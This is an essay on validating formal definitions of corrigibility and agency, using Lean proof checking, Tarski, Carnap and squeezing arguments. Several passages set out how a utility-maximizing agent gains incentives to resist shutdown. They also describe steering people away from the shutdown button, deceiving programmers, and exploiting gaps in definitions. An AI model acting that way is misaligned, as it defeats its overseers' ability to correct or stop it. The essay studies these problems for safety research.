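# Validating that formal definitions of corrigibility and agency match their informal meaning

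## Corrigibility, agency and what a proof assistant checks

In AI safety, a corrigible system is one that accepts and assists correction or shutdown by its overseers, without manipulating them. An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. The informal notion of such a word is what competent people mean by it before anyone has formalized it. A formal definition expresses that notion in mathematics or code, without relying on the reader's understanding of the word. Nobody can prove that a system is corrigible until the word has an exact meaning. Proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a formal proof, can certify that a theorem follows from a definition, but not that the definition captures what people mean by "corrigible" or "agent". People have to establish that by other means, which is harder for these two words than for most of mathematics.

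### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the notion with an argument about incentives. Take an agent that maximizes a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes. Whatever the function rewards, the agent will usually get more of it by carrying on, so it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off or change the function. The reason survives even if the agent learns that its programmers made a mistake, because the corrected function looks worse by the standards of the current one. A corrigible agent is one that does not behave this way. It meets at least four conditions:

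1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Any new agent it creates must be corrigible too.

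This description is in English and relies on the reader already knowing what manipulation is. It is also open-ended. Soares and colleagues wrote that they were "not yet sure" what corrigible behavior entails.

The same paper also lists five requirements that are easy to confuse with these clauses. They address a narrower problem, the design of a utility function for an agent with a shutdown button. The function should make the agent shut down when someone presses the button, give it no reason to prevent a press and no reason to cause one, extend obedience to any agents it builds, and otherwise leave it to pursue its ordinary goal. The requirements don't cover repairing a broken button, and they cover deception only where it affects whether the button is pressed. Yet Nayebi (2026) restates them as the definition of corrigibility. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) instead applies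 the word to goals, and calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid proper goal updates or shutdown. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define a variant, shutdown instructability, which an agent has only relative to a particular human. A proof that a system is "corrigible" could therefore establish different things depending on which definition it uses.

The clause about successors also involves agency, because verifying that a system creates only corrigible agents requires knowing what counts as an agent.

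### Agency, and what "embedded" adds

Agency has no comparable list of clauses. People and goldfish are agents, rocks are not, and corporations and trees are debatable. Most formal work starts by modeling the agent as separate from its environment and choosing the action $a$ with the highest score $f(a)$, written $\arg\max_a f(a)$.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the picture with Alexei, who is playing a video game that takes in button presses and puts out pixels. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head, nothing in the game can alter him, and he never has to think about himself. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a well-known mathematical model of such a player. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far and gives an environment program $q$ of length $\ell(q)$ the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so shorter programs count for more. It then takes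 the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it.

Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to change. An embedded agent like Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than the world it has to model, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it. Much of Alexei's picture therefore fails for her. Emmy's decision is itself a fact about her world, and she takes only one action, so it is not clear what it means to compare that action with the ones she does not take. A definition that needs a function from actions to scores therefore cannot be applied to her.

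Real AI systems are in Emmy's position because they run on hardware in the world they act on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set out to prove where AIXI fails as a model of embedded agency, but no settled theory has replaced it yet. The polished formal definition of agency therefore describes a kind of agent that no physical system is. Corrigibility has several competing formal definitions.

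### What Lean checks

Lean is the proof assistant that matters most here. Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013, according to *About*, a history by Lean FRO, the non-profit that now develops it. Since 2017, Lean's users have been building Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems written in Lean, so an author who needs prime numbers or probabilities can use the definitions already there.

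The parts of a Lean file that matter here are definitions, statements and proofs. A definition names an expression, a statement is a sentence that uses such names, and a proof is what a human or machine offers in support of a statement. Lean treats the statement as a type, roughly a specification of what would count as a proof of it, and the proof as a term. A small piece of code called the kernel checks whether the term has that type. People rarely write terms by hand, as *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) explains in an introduction for newcomers. They use tactics, which are high-level commands that build the term step by step. Nobody has to trust the tactics, or the AI system that chose them, because the kernel checks the finished term regardless of where it came from.

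Lean rejects a malformed definition. For example, if an author declares that a function returns a number and then gives an equation as its value, Lean reports a type mismatch. But Lean accepts a well-formed definition even if it describes the wrong concept.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and describes increasingly strict checks on the proof. A user can list the axioms the proof depends on, which should be only Lean's three standard ones, and replay the proof through the kernel. To guard against a malicious author, the user can write the statement in a separate trusted file and run the Comparator tool, which confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. Even then, the manual lists human error in the trusted statement as something that could be wrong.

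### A proof of "Goldbach's conjecture"

Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even integer greater than 2 is the sum of two primes: 8 is 5 + 3, and 36 is 29 + 7. It goes back to letters between Christian Goldbach and Leonhard Euler in 1742, and, as The Irish Times' *Goldbach’s conjecture* recounts, many mathematicians have tried to prove it and failed. In Lean it takes two lines. Daniel Weber wrote them on the Lean community's chat, in answer to a beginner's question about how definitions can go wrong, rzeta0's *definitions are not proved* (2024). Here is the definition:

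```lean
def GoldbachConjecture : Prop := 1 + 1 = 2
```

`Prop` marks the thing named as a proposition, and its content stands after the `:=`. The theorem follows:

```lean
theorem goldbach : GoldbachConjecture := rfl
```

The proof, `rfl`, works because both sides of the equation compute to 2. Lean correctly accepts both lines, and they introduce no contradiction. Ilmārs Cīrulis, another participant in the thread, observed that a definition makes no claim. It only introduces a name, so it cannot contradict an axiom. The error arises only when a reader gives the name `GoldbachConjecture` its usual meaning.

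Anyone who opens this file will spot the trick. Weber's worry was about definitions that are much more subtly off, such as this one:

```lean
def GoldbachConjecture : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, Odd p ∧ Odd q ∧ p + q = n
```

The formal statement means that every even number n greater than 2 is the sum of two odd numbers p and q. It has the right form and uses the variable names a number theorist would use, but it has `Odd` where it should have `Prime`, so choosing 1 and n − 1 proves it at once.

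In November 2026 the same question arose over a real theorem. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of primes. He had found the proof with the AI model Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable version. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explained that Lean confirms the claim at the top of the file but cannot confirm that this claim is the Riemann hypothesis.

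Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* before any proof existed. Checkers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), and several proof checkers accepted the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore certified "both the statement and the proof" in a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

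### Validity, faithfulness and adequacy

Validity means that the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms, which the kernel checks. Faithfulness means that a formal text has the same content as a given informal text, such as a sentence in a textbook. Adequacy means that a formal definition covers the cases that the informal notion covers and excludes the rest. For adequacy, there may be no settled text to compare the definition with.

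People who translate mathematics into Lean routinely distinguish validity from faithfulness. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), a report on formalizing a probability textbook, separates Lean code that is merely valid from code that represents the intended mathematics. The review rules in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) count a faithful statement as progress even if it still lacks a proof, but require reviewers to undo an unfaithful one even if someone has proved it.

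Adequacy hardly comes up in such projects, because the words already have settled textbook definitions. Number theorists similarly agree on the exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so a formal version only needs to be faithful to it. A formal definition of "corrigible" must also be adequate. Suppose someone faithfully formalizes the requirement that the agent shut down when its programmers press the button. The result would still be inadequate as a definition of corrigibility, because it allows an agent that lies to its programmers so that they never press the button.

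A small example of the gap sits in the 2015 paper itself. Soares and colleagues model an agent that acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. Without a press, the agent scores the outcome by its ordinary utility function. After a press, it gets a fixed payoff $c$ for shutting down. Now compare a default action, worth $v$ by the ordinary function, with an alternative worth only $v'$ that makes a press less likely. Let $q$ be the probability of no press after the default action and $q + \delta$ the probability after the alternative. The expected scores are

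$$q\,v + (1-q)\,c \quad\text{and}\quad (q+\delta)\,v' + (1-q-\delta)\,c,$$

and the alternative comes out ahead whenever

$$c < v' - \frac{q\,(v-v')}{\delta}.$$

Suppose that, if nobody presses the shutdown button, one action is worth 10 and another is worth 9. The second action keeps people away from the button, which raises the chance of no press from 50% to 90%. The agent then prefers the second, less valuable action whenever its payoff from being shut down is below 7.75.

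Soares and colleagues call the alternative a manipulative action. The algebra is correct, and a proof assistant would accept it. But as they point out, an action is not manipulative just because it gives something up and makes a press less likely. An agent that takes extra trouble to make a new subagent corrigible, and thereby reassures its programmers, fits the formula without manipulating anyone. Many manipulative acts do not fit it. Their theorem still holds because it needs only one manipulative act of this form. The formula would be wrong as a general definition of manipulation, even though it is precise and checkable.

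### Why a wrong definition matters here

A bad definition of corrigibility could have more serious consequences than a bad definition of Goldbach's conjecture, which would only embarrass its author. Soares and colleagues thought that failure to produce corrigible agents seemed sufficient reason to give up on a project, and a developer who agreed might require a machine-checked proof of corrigibility before going ahead. If the definition were inadequate, the proof would still be valid but would establish a different property, such as that the system stops when someone presses the button, regardless of what it does to the people who might press it.

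We also can't assume that a gap between a formal definition and the informal notion will stay harmless, because an optimizer under pressure to satisfy the definition tends to find the cases where the two differ. Soares and colleagues recall a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator. One solution used the circuit board's tracks as a radio and picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. It met the specification but was not what anyone wanted. Soares and colleagues object to explicit penalties for deception on similar grounds, since an agent with a reason to deceive would then search for ways of influencing its programmers that the formal definition of "deception" misses.

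The discussion so far assumes that people write the definitions, which is becoming less true. AI systems write everything in Tau Ceti, a Lean library that started in July 2026, while humans direct and review its roadmaps. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that the company AxiomMath has used AI agents to turn 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, a reference work in algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. An AI could write definitions of corrigibility and agency too. It might be a science-only AI, a proposed kind of system trained without data it could use to model humans or itself.

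## What it takes for a definition to match a notion

Whoever writes a formal definition of corrigibility, a person or an AI, somebody still has to decide whether it is adequate. It would be convenient if Lean could decide that too. A short argument concludes that it cannot:

1. A proof relates formal objects to one another.
2. An informal notion is not a formal object.
3. So no proof can establish that a formal definition matches an informal notion.

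The mathematician Timothy Chow defended much the same conclusion in *Mathlib as a source of definitions* (Chow, Meiburg and Vergo, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat. His example was the group, a basic structure in algebra. Mathematicians can define groups in Lean or in set theory, and the two definitions are different formal objects. To prove that they express the same concept, we need another theory in which to compare them, which somebody has to choose and trust. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who champions Lean, replied that theorems about groups don't depend on such implementation details.

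Buzzard is right about groups, and Chow agreed that the problem seldom matters in practice, because people rarely dispute what a formalization should capture, but it matters more when they do. The logician Sergei Artemov has given a proof within Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, that those axioms are consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem seems to rule out such a proof, but whether it does depends on which formal statement expresses "consistent". Artemov argues that the usual one is not what David Hilbert had in mind.

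### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of Lean's kernel, which handles only terms and types, but false of proof in mathematicians' ordinary sense. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, gives a counterexample. Informally, a function on whole numbers is computable if someone could work out its values by following a finite list of simple rules, with no limit on time or paper. One formal candidate for this notion is the class of primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those a program can compute using only loops that run a number of times known before they start. The class includes addition, multiplication and most everyday functions.

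Now write out the definitions of all primitive recursive functions with one input in a systematic order, $f_0, f_1, f_2, \dots$, and let

$$d(n) = f_n(n) + 1.$$

We can compute $d(n)$ by finding definition number $n$, applying it to $n$ and adding 1. But $d$ differs from every function on the list, since it disagrees with $f_n$ at the input $n$. So $d$ is computable but not primitive recursive, and primitive recursion is too narrow a definition of computability. Smith calls this "a mathematical proof by any sane standard", although its conclusion is about an informal notion.

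The proof works because it needs only one judgment about the informal notion, that $d$ is computable. Showing that a definition matches the notion would require a judgment about every case. Proof is therefore much better suited to showing that a definition is inadequate than to showing that it is adequate. Similarly, a single counterexample was enough to refute the formula for manipulation in the 2015 corrigibility paper.

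We can get around the second premise by giving the informal notion a formal name. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (Dean and Kurokawa, 2021) describes the general procedure, which is to add an undefined word for the notion to a mathematical language, write down principles about it that people accept, and reason from those. In Lean, an author could declare `Corrigible` without defining it and add the axiom that no corrigible agent deceives its programmers. The kernel would then check proofs about `Corrigible` like any others. It would not check whether the axiom is true of corrigibility, although the axiom would appear in the list of axioms for any proof that used it.

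Any argument that a formal definition matches an informal notion rests on at least one claim about the notion that people have to accept without a formal proof. Notions differ greatly in how many such claims the argument needs and how hard those claims are to accept.

### Carnap's four requirements

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap did not expect proof here. In 1950 he described a task he called explication, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as defining as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". Since one of the two concepts is inexact, Carnap thought we cannot say exactly whether an explication is right or wrong, only whether it is more or less satisfactory. He judged it by four requirements:

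- **Similarity.** People can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one.
- **Exactness.** Explicit rules govern its use.
- **Fruitfulness.** It supports many general statements, such as scientific laws or theorems.
- **Simplicity.** It is as simple as the other requirements allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that this one comes into play only once the others are satisfied.

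Only Carnap's similarity criterion concerns the match with the old notion, and he allowed considerable differences between the two. His example was the word "fish", which once covered whales and other animals that live in water. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales, which is more useful because the animals it covers have far more in common.

Giving up some awkward cases in return for better theorems is riskier for corrigibility, because an optimizer may seek out the cases where the definition and the informal notion differ, and those may be the cases that matter most. Where the informal notion is itself unsettled about a case, though, Carnap's permissiveness seems right, and the definition can settle it either way.

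An explication also has to start from a particular use of the word. De Benedetto (2023) recounts that Carnap found two notions behind "probability", one logical and one about frequencies. The logician Alfred Tarski set out to define "true" as it applies to sentences and left out uses such as "a true friend".

### Tarski's condition for truth

Tarski asked for more than similarity. In *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (1944) he laid down a test that a definition of truth must pass to be what he called materially adequate. It must imply every equivalence of the form

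> X is true if, and only if, p,

where a sentence replaces "p" and a name of that sentence replaces "X". For example, the sentence "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white. Tarski's name for this test, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski’s Truth Definitions*, was Convention T.

Any two definitions that pass Convention T agree on which sentences are true. Both apply to "snow is white" exactly when snow is white, and the same reasoning covers every other sentence in the language. Anyone who accepts Convention T can therefore show that a definition matches the notion of truth by proving that it passes. Convention T also states the condition for each sentence without the word "true", by using the sentence itself.

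Corrigibility has no equivalent of Convention T. A similar test would have to specify, for each agent and situation, the conditions under which the agent counts as corrigible. Stating those conditions would require words like "manipulate", which are about as hard to define as "corrigible".

Even obvious requirements can be impossible to meet together. If a sentence states that it is itself not true, its equivalence would make it true if and only if it is not true. Tarski concluded that a language with the ordinary laws of logic cannot define truth for all of its own sentences. He defined truth only for formal languages, using a richer language to do so, and thought that any solution for everyday language could only be approximate.

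Tarski also did not think he could prove that Convention T captures what people mean by "true". He proposed using questionnaires to find out. In one group, he reported, only 15% agreed that "agreeing with reality" was what they meant by "true", while 90% agreed that "it is snowing" is true if, and only if, it is snowing. This did not surprise him, since people often do not understand an abstract formula but can judge a plain example. That is a reason to test definitions of corrigibility by asking people about particular agents rather than about the definitions.

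Tarski also remarked that the surest way to check his definition against the classical ones would be to ask the people who had proposed them, but they had died. Researchers can still ask the people who introduced corrigibility, though those people were unsure themselves.

### Why computability worked

Computability is the usual example of an informal notion that people have defined exactly. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church defined it formally using a calculus of functions, Kurt Gödel using systems of equations, and Alan Turing using an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. All three definitions turned out to describe the same functions. Church's Thesis is the claim that these are exactly the functions that are computable in the informal sense.

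According to Smith, the thesis is supported but not proved by the fact that nobody has found a counterexample and that different ways of making the notion precise agree. Agreement between definitions is good evidence when their authors started from different ideas, but they could all have missed the same thing.

Turing argued from the informal notion of computability to the formal one. He considered a person calculating with pencil and paper, who can take in only so many symbols at once, be in only finitely many states of mind, and make only a small change at each step. A machine with those limits can copy every step, so it can compute anything the person can. The logician Georg Kreisel, whom Dean and Kurokawa quote, found this analysis "quite convincing" and also stressed how stable the notion is when the formulation changes.

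Definitions of corrigibility have not converged like this. Hudson's definition and Carey and Everitt's don't even apply to the same kind of thing. Anyone trying to prove such definitions equivalent would first have to choose how to translate one into the other, and that choice would need defending.

### Kreisel's squeezing argument

Kreisel also found the most serious objection to the argument that adequacy lies beyond proof. His case was logical validity. A sentence is valid in the informal sense if it is true because of its form, whatever its non-logical words mean and whatever things exist. "Either every swan is white or some swan is not white" is an example. Kreisel limited himself to first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some". Eastaugh (2026), in *From foundations to applications*, sets out the argument in these steps:

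1. If the rules of first-order logic derive a sentence, the sentence is valid. Each rule preserves truth, so a chain of them does too.
2. If a sentence is valid, it is true in every model, meaning every set of objects together with an interpretation of the non-logical words. A model in which it failed would be a counterexample.
3. If a sentence is true in every model, the rules derive it. This is Gödel's completeness theorem.

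In first-order logic, every derivable sentence is valid, every valid sentence is true in every model, and every sentence true in every model is derivable. The informal notion of validity therefore applies to exactly the same sentences as the two formal notions, derivability and truth in every model.

The informal notion doesn't specify how large structures may be, and some, such as the universe of all sets, are too large to be sets. A sentence might conceivably be true in every set-sized model but false in one of these larger structures. The squeeze rules this out, because by step 3 the sentence would be derivable, and by step 1 it would therefore be valid.

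The general pattern is easy to state in Lean. Here `I` is the informal notion, `S` a formal condition sufficient for it and `N` a formal condition necessary for it:

```lean
theorem squeeze {α : Type} {S I N : α → Prop}
    (h1 : ∀ x, S x → I x)
    (h2 : ∀ x, I x → N x)
    (h3 : ∀ x, N x → S x) :
    ∀ x, I x ↔ S x :=
  fun x => ⟨fun hI => h3 x (h2 x hI), h1 x⟩
```

The proof takes one line. In an application, `h3` would be a theorem with a formal proof. But `h1` and `h2` mention the informal notion, so people have to accept them on other grounds. Chow made this point in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory* (2016), replying to someone who had raised squeezing arguments against him on a mailing list. He said that only the part of the argument about the formal stand-in is mathematical, not the part linking it to the informal concept.

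That is correct, so formal proof alone still never establishes a match. But Kreisel's argument makes this limitation much less serious. A careful person could doubt the sweeping claim "this definition captures validity". Hardly anyone who understands classical logic would deny that "these rules never lead from truth to falsehood" or that "a counterexample shows that a sentence is not valid", and the completeness theorem lets us derive the sweeping claim from these two. The theorem does add a small commitment because, as Eastaugh points out, it requires the existence of sets that no computer program could list.

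Smith adds that everyday ideas about what follows from what are too loose for any squeeze. People have no settled answer to whether "the cup contains some water" entails "the cup contains some H₂O molecules", or whether everything follows from a contradiction. Kreisel's argument starts only after someone has chosen a classical notion of validity that answers both questions. Similarly, Church's Thesis has a definite subject only after "can be computed" has been sharpened to "can be computed by a step-by-step procedure, ignoring time and paper". On this view, a squeeze shows that a partly sharpened notion already has exact boundaries, but not that the sharpening was right.

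A squeezing argument for corrigibility would need a formal condition that everyone agrees is sufficient, another that everyone agrees is necessary, and a proof that anything meeting the necessary condition also meets the sufficient one. Necessary conditions look easier to find, since hardly anyone would call an agent corrigible if it cut the wire to its shutdown button to stay on. A sufficient condition has to exclude every form of manipulation, including forms nobody has thought of. Shutdown instructability is a candidate only if its clauses exclude them all.

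Without the final proof, the two conditions only set bounds on the notion. Smith compares this with tallness. A man over seven foot is certainly tall and one under five foot is certainly not, but the cases in between are undecided. Such bounds could still be useful for safety, because a developer could require systems to meet the sufficient condition and accept that some corrigible systems would fail it.

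### When people disagree about the notion

A squeeze also requires people to share a notion, and they don't entirely share one of shutdown. Elliott Thornley (2024) describes the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and otherwise pursue goals competently. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replaces the button with a shutdown request, which may come through a button or in some other form. He also limits the requirements to specified circumstances, because different shutdown behavior may be desirable in different circumstances. The version he goes on to use covers circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Finally, he drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, since he doesn't assume that an agent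 does wrong by encouraging shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe.

These changes reverse the verdict on some agents. Suppose that each agent below meets the requirements in every respect not mentioned:

| Agent | Thornley | Thorstad, catastrophic version |
|---|---|---|
| Realizes that its work will cause an existential catastrophe and presses its own button | Fails | Passes |
| Ignores the button when no catastrophe is in prospect | Fails | Passes |
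| Obeys the button, but ignores a spoken request to stop when its actions would lead to existential catastrophe | Passes | Fails |

No definition can match both versions, and neither is simply a stricter form of the other. A proof assistant cannot make the choice.

There are good reasons for and against Thornley's clause. It excludes an agent that gets someone to press its shutdown button because it scores being shut down above carrying on with its task. Such an agent would be useless, and its programmers would no longer control when it stops. But the clause also seems to exclude an agent that honestly warns its programmers of a disaster so that they will switch it off. The 2015 paper supports both sides, since it calls for agents that preferably help their programmers turn them off, and for utility functions that give them no reason to cause a button press.

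The two philosophers also have different purposes. Thornley wants a design target, while Thorstad asks whether the difficulty of shutting systems down supports arguments for existential risk, and only catastrophic cases matter to those arguments. Thorstad also sets aside deception, repair of safety measures and the other parts of corrigibility. Their disagreement therefore concerns one component of corrigibility, but any full definition has to settle whether the agent that presses its own button is corrigible.

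Tarski advised people in such disputes to stop asking which conception is right and to use different words for different concepts. He said he wouldn't mind if a congress of truth theorists voted to reserve "true" for a rival notion and to call his own "frue". Thorstad does something similar by naming his version the catastrophic shutdown problem. Kreisel wrote that a first look at a traditional notion nearly always turns up ambiguities, and people then fear there will be no end to them, but in many cases a few distinctions were enough. That could be true of shutdown, where much of the disagreement would disappear if people separated honest warnings from other ways of causing someone to press the shutdown button. Agency may be harder if whether something is an agent depends on the frame of reference.

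### What to call the formal property

A disagreement between the AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Koen Holtman also involved different words. Holtman's 2019 paper constructs a safety layer for utility-maximizing agents and proves that it makes them corrigible under stated conditions. In the proofs, "corrigible" means having six formal properties, five of which come from the 2015 paper.

Turner objected that the paper calls an agent corrigible when it has only shown that the agent satisfies a formal property, which might correspond to corrigible behavior in some situations. He gave an example of how the property and the behavior can differ. If the agent receives the off switch's state as a 0 or a 1, a falling rock can produce the same signal as a human hand. In his own work on power-seeking, Turner writes the formal quantity as POWER, keeps "power" for the ordinary notion, and argues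 separately that POWER is a reasonable proxy for power.

Holtman replied that Turner had described the paper broadly correctly, and wondered why anyone would have expected something else. He argued that mathematicians routinely use a word both in its informal sense and as shorthand for the properties they have defined, and trust readers to tell which is meant. He added that people who dislike a definition will complain about it whether or not the term is capitalized. This did not satisfy Turner, because he read the promise in the abstract of a way to add corrigibility to arbitrarily advanced agents as a claim about how real systems would behave once deployed.

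Holtman's defense works for a word like "group", which every reader understands the same way. It is weaker for "corrigible", because readers understand it differently and some may decide whether to deploy a system after reading only the abstract. Holtman's own experience supports Turner. He had assumed that safety researchers would take the word to mean the requirements in the 2015 paper, but later in 2019 he discovered that they used it to mean many different things. He has avoided it as far as possible in his more recent technical papers.

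## Sanity lemmas: proving that a definition behaves as expected

A careful name for a formal property prevents some misreadings, but readers still need evidence of how the property behaves. Sanity lemmas can supply some of that evidence. They are theorems that people prove about a definition only to show that it behaves as the informal notion should. A person states an expectation, for instance that no corrigible agent cuts the wire to its shutdown button, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks a proof that the definition meets it. If the definition doesn't meet the expectation, either the definition or the expectation has to change.

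### Five kinds of lemma

Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, gives a toy definition that is useful for practice. Suppose a Lean library defines `IsPrime` to mean "prime in the usual sense and greater than 3". The library can then prove, correctly, that every `IsPrime` number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. That is false of primes in the usual sense, since 2 and 3 are counterexamples. Here is how the definition fares against five kinds of sanity lemma:

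| Kind of lemma | What it rules out | Example for primes | Result for `IsPrime` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something satisfies the definition and something fails it | A vacuous definition | 5 is prime and 6 is not | Passes |
| An expected consequence follows | A definition that cannot support a standard theorem | Every whole number above 1 has a prime factor | Fails: 2 has none |
| A known value comes out right | Mistakes that change that value | There are four primes below 10 | Fails: it finds two |
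| The definition agrees with an older one where both apply | Any difference in the cases they share | The primes are the numbers that satisfy Mathlib's `Nat.Prime` | Fails at 2 and 3 |
| The object is the only one with its properties | Every rival that is not equivalent | The primes are the only set of whole numbers above 1 in which no member divides another and some member divides each whole number above 1 | Fails: no member divides 2 |

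Whether a sanity lemma reveals a mistake in a definition depends on which consequence the author picks. `IsPrime` also satisfies the lemma that there are infinitely many primes, so an author who tried only that lemma would not have noticed the mistake.

The uniqueness lemma in the last row is the most powerful, and its proof is short. Any set with the two properties must contain every prime, because a prime's only divisor above 1 is itself. It cannot contain a composite number, because every composite number has a smaller prime factor, which is already in the set. The set therefore contains exactly the primes.

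Checking agreement with an older definition needs some care, because two formal objects can match in one respect and differ in another. Guu's own project proved a theorem in Lean that connects the Monster, an enormous finite group, with a function from number theory. The proof combined two Lean libraries that represented the same algebra in different coordinates, so the project had to translate one set of coordinates into the other and prove that the translation preserved the algebra's product and bilinear form. Guu warns that even an isomorphism does not establish that two objects match as intended, since that depends on what later results need the isomorphism to preserve. For example, a one-to-one correspondence between two formal models of a policy could pair policies that shut down with policies that don't.

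### Vacuous definitions

A vacuous definition is one that everything, or nothing, satisfies for an unintended reason. Suppose an author requires a corrigible agent to stop when someone presses its button and, by a slip, also requires it to keep working at all times. If the model includes a button press, no agent can do both. Lean will then accept a proof that every corrigible agent is safe:

```lean
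theorem corrigible_safe {Agent : Type} {Corrigible Safe : Agent → Prop}
    (h : ∀ a, ¬ Corrigible a) : ∀ a, Corrigible a → Safe a :=
  fun a ha => absurd ha (h a)
```

The same proof would show that every corrigible agent is unsafe. The opposite mistake is to use a model in which nobody ever presses the button, so that every agent satisfies "stops when someone presses the button". Vacuity is common enough that *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) checks for it separately when auditing AI-written Lean.

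An author can show that some agents satisfy a definition and others don't by giving an example of each. An agent that never does anything would satisfy many definitions of corrigibility, so a competent agent that passes is better evidence that the definition behaves as expected.

A useful list of sanity lemmas needs both the form "no corrigible agent does X" and the form "this agent is corrigible". Lemmas of the first form stay true as the definition narrows, even if no agent satisfies it, so they cannot show that it is too narrow. Lemmas of the second form stay true as the definition broadens, so they cannot show that it is too broad.

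### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Mathematicians faced the problem of vacuity in earnest in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check in Lean a theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze. Scholze thought it might be his most important theorem so far. About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists took part, led by Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, and they finished in July 2022. The theorem says that, for real numbers $0 < p' < p \le 1$,

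$$\operatorname{Ext}^i(\mathcal{M}_{p'}(S), V) = 0 \quad\text{for all } i \ge 1.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_{p'}(S)$ is a space of measures and $V$ is a $p$-Banach space, which is a space with a notion of length. For ordinary groups, $\operatorname{Ext}^1(A,B)$, a standard construction in algebra, describes the ways to build a larger group out of $B$ and $A$. Suppose both are $\mathbb{Z}/2$, the numbers 0 and 1 with 1 + 1 = 0. We can put two copies side by side, or we can use $\mathbb{Z}/4$, the arithmetic of a four-hour clock, which contains one copy of $\mathbb{Z}/2$ (the hours 0 and 2) and becomes another if we treat those two hours as the same. So $\operatorname{Ext}^1(\mathbb{Z}/2,\mathbb{Z}/2)$ has two elements. When $\operatorname{Ext}^1(A,B)$ is zero, the only way to combine the groups is to put them side by side.

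The theorem says that certain Ext groups are zero, so it would be trivially true if the team had defined Ext to be zero everywhere. According to the Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment*, the team joked about having done this by accident, then had to work out how to convince themselves that they hadn't. A subtler mistake might have made all condensed abelian groups, the objects the theorem deals with, trivial. In response, the team wrote a folder of examples covering the theorem's main ingredients, written so that mathematicians with hardly any experience of Lean could follow it.

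For Ext they proved two main results. One is a known value, which the Lean community post describes as the first exercise for anyone learning about Ext:

$$\operatorname{Ext}^1(\mathbb{Z}/n, \mathbb{Z}/n) \cong \mathbb{Z}/n \quad\text{for } n \ne 0.$$

A definition of Ext that always gave zero would fail this lemma at $n = 2$. The lemma excludes $n = 0$ because $\mathbb{Z}/0$ is the group of integers, for which $\operatorname{Ext}^1$ is zero.

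The other result is a universal property. The Ext groups form a sequence that starts with $\operatorname{Ext}^0(X,Y)$, which is the group $\operatorname{Hom}(X,Y)$ of structure-preserving maps from $X$ to $Y$. When one object is built out of two others, connecting maps link their Ext groups in a precise way. Mathematicians call a sequence with such links a δ-functor, and there are many besides Ext. The team proved that if $G$ is any other δ-functor, then any natural map from Hom to its starting term $G^0$ extends in exactly one way to a map from the whole Ext sequence to $G$. This determines Ext:

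1. Suppose that another δ-functor, $E$, also starts with Hom and has the same property.
2. There is then exactly one map from Ext to $E$ that leaves Hom unchanged, and exactly one back.
3. Applying one and then the other gives a map from Ext to itself that leaves Hom unchanged. Doing nothing is also such a map, and there is only one, so the two maps undo each other.

Ext and $E$ are therefore isomorphic. The universal property excludes every definition that is not equivalent to the right one, not just the one basic mistake that the value for $\mathbb{Z}/n$ excludes.

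The folder treats the real numbers in the same way. It has a proof that Lean's reals form an ordered field, meaning that we can add, subtract, multiply, divide and compare them, and that every non-empty set of them with an upper bound has a least upper bound. The fractions don't meet this last condition, since those whose square is less than 2 have no least upper bound among the fractions. The folder also has a proof that any other ordered field with this least-upper-bound property is isomorphic to Lean's reals in exactly one way. A reader who accepts that description of the reals doesn't need to know how Lean constructs them.

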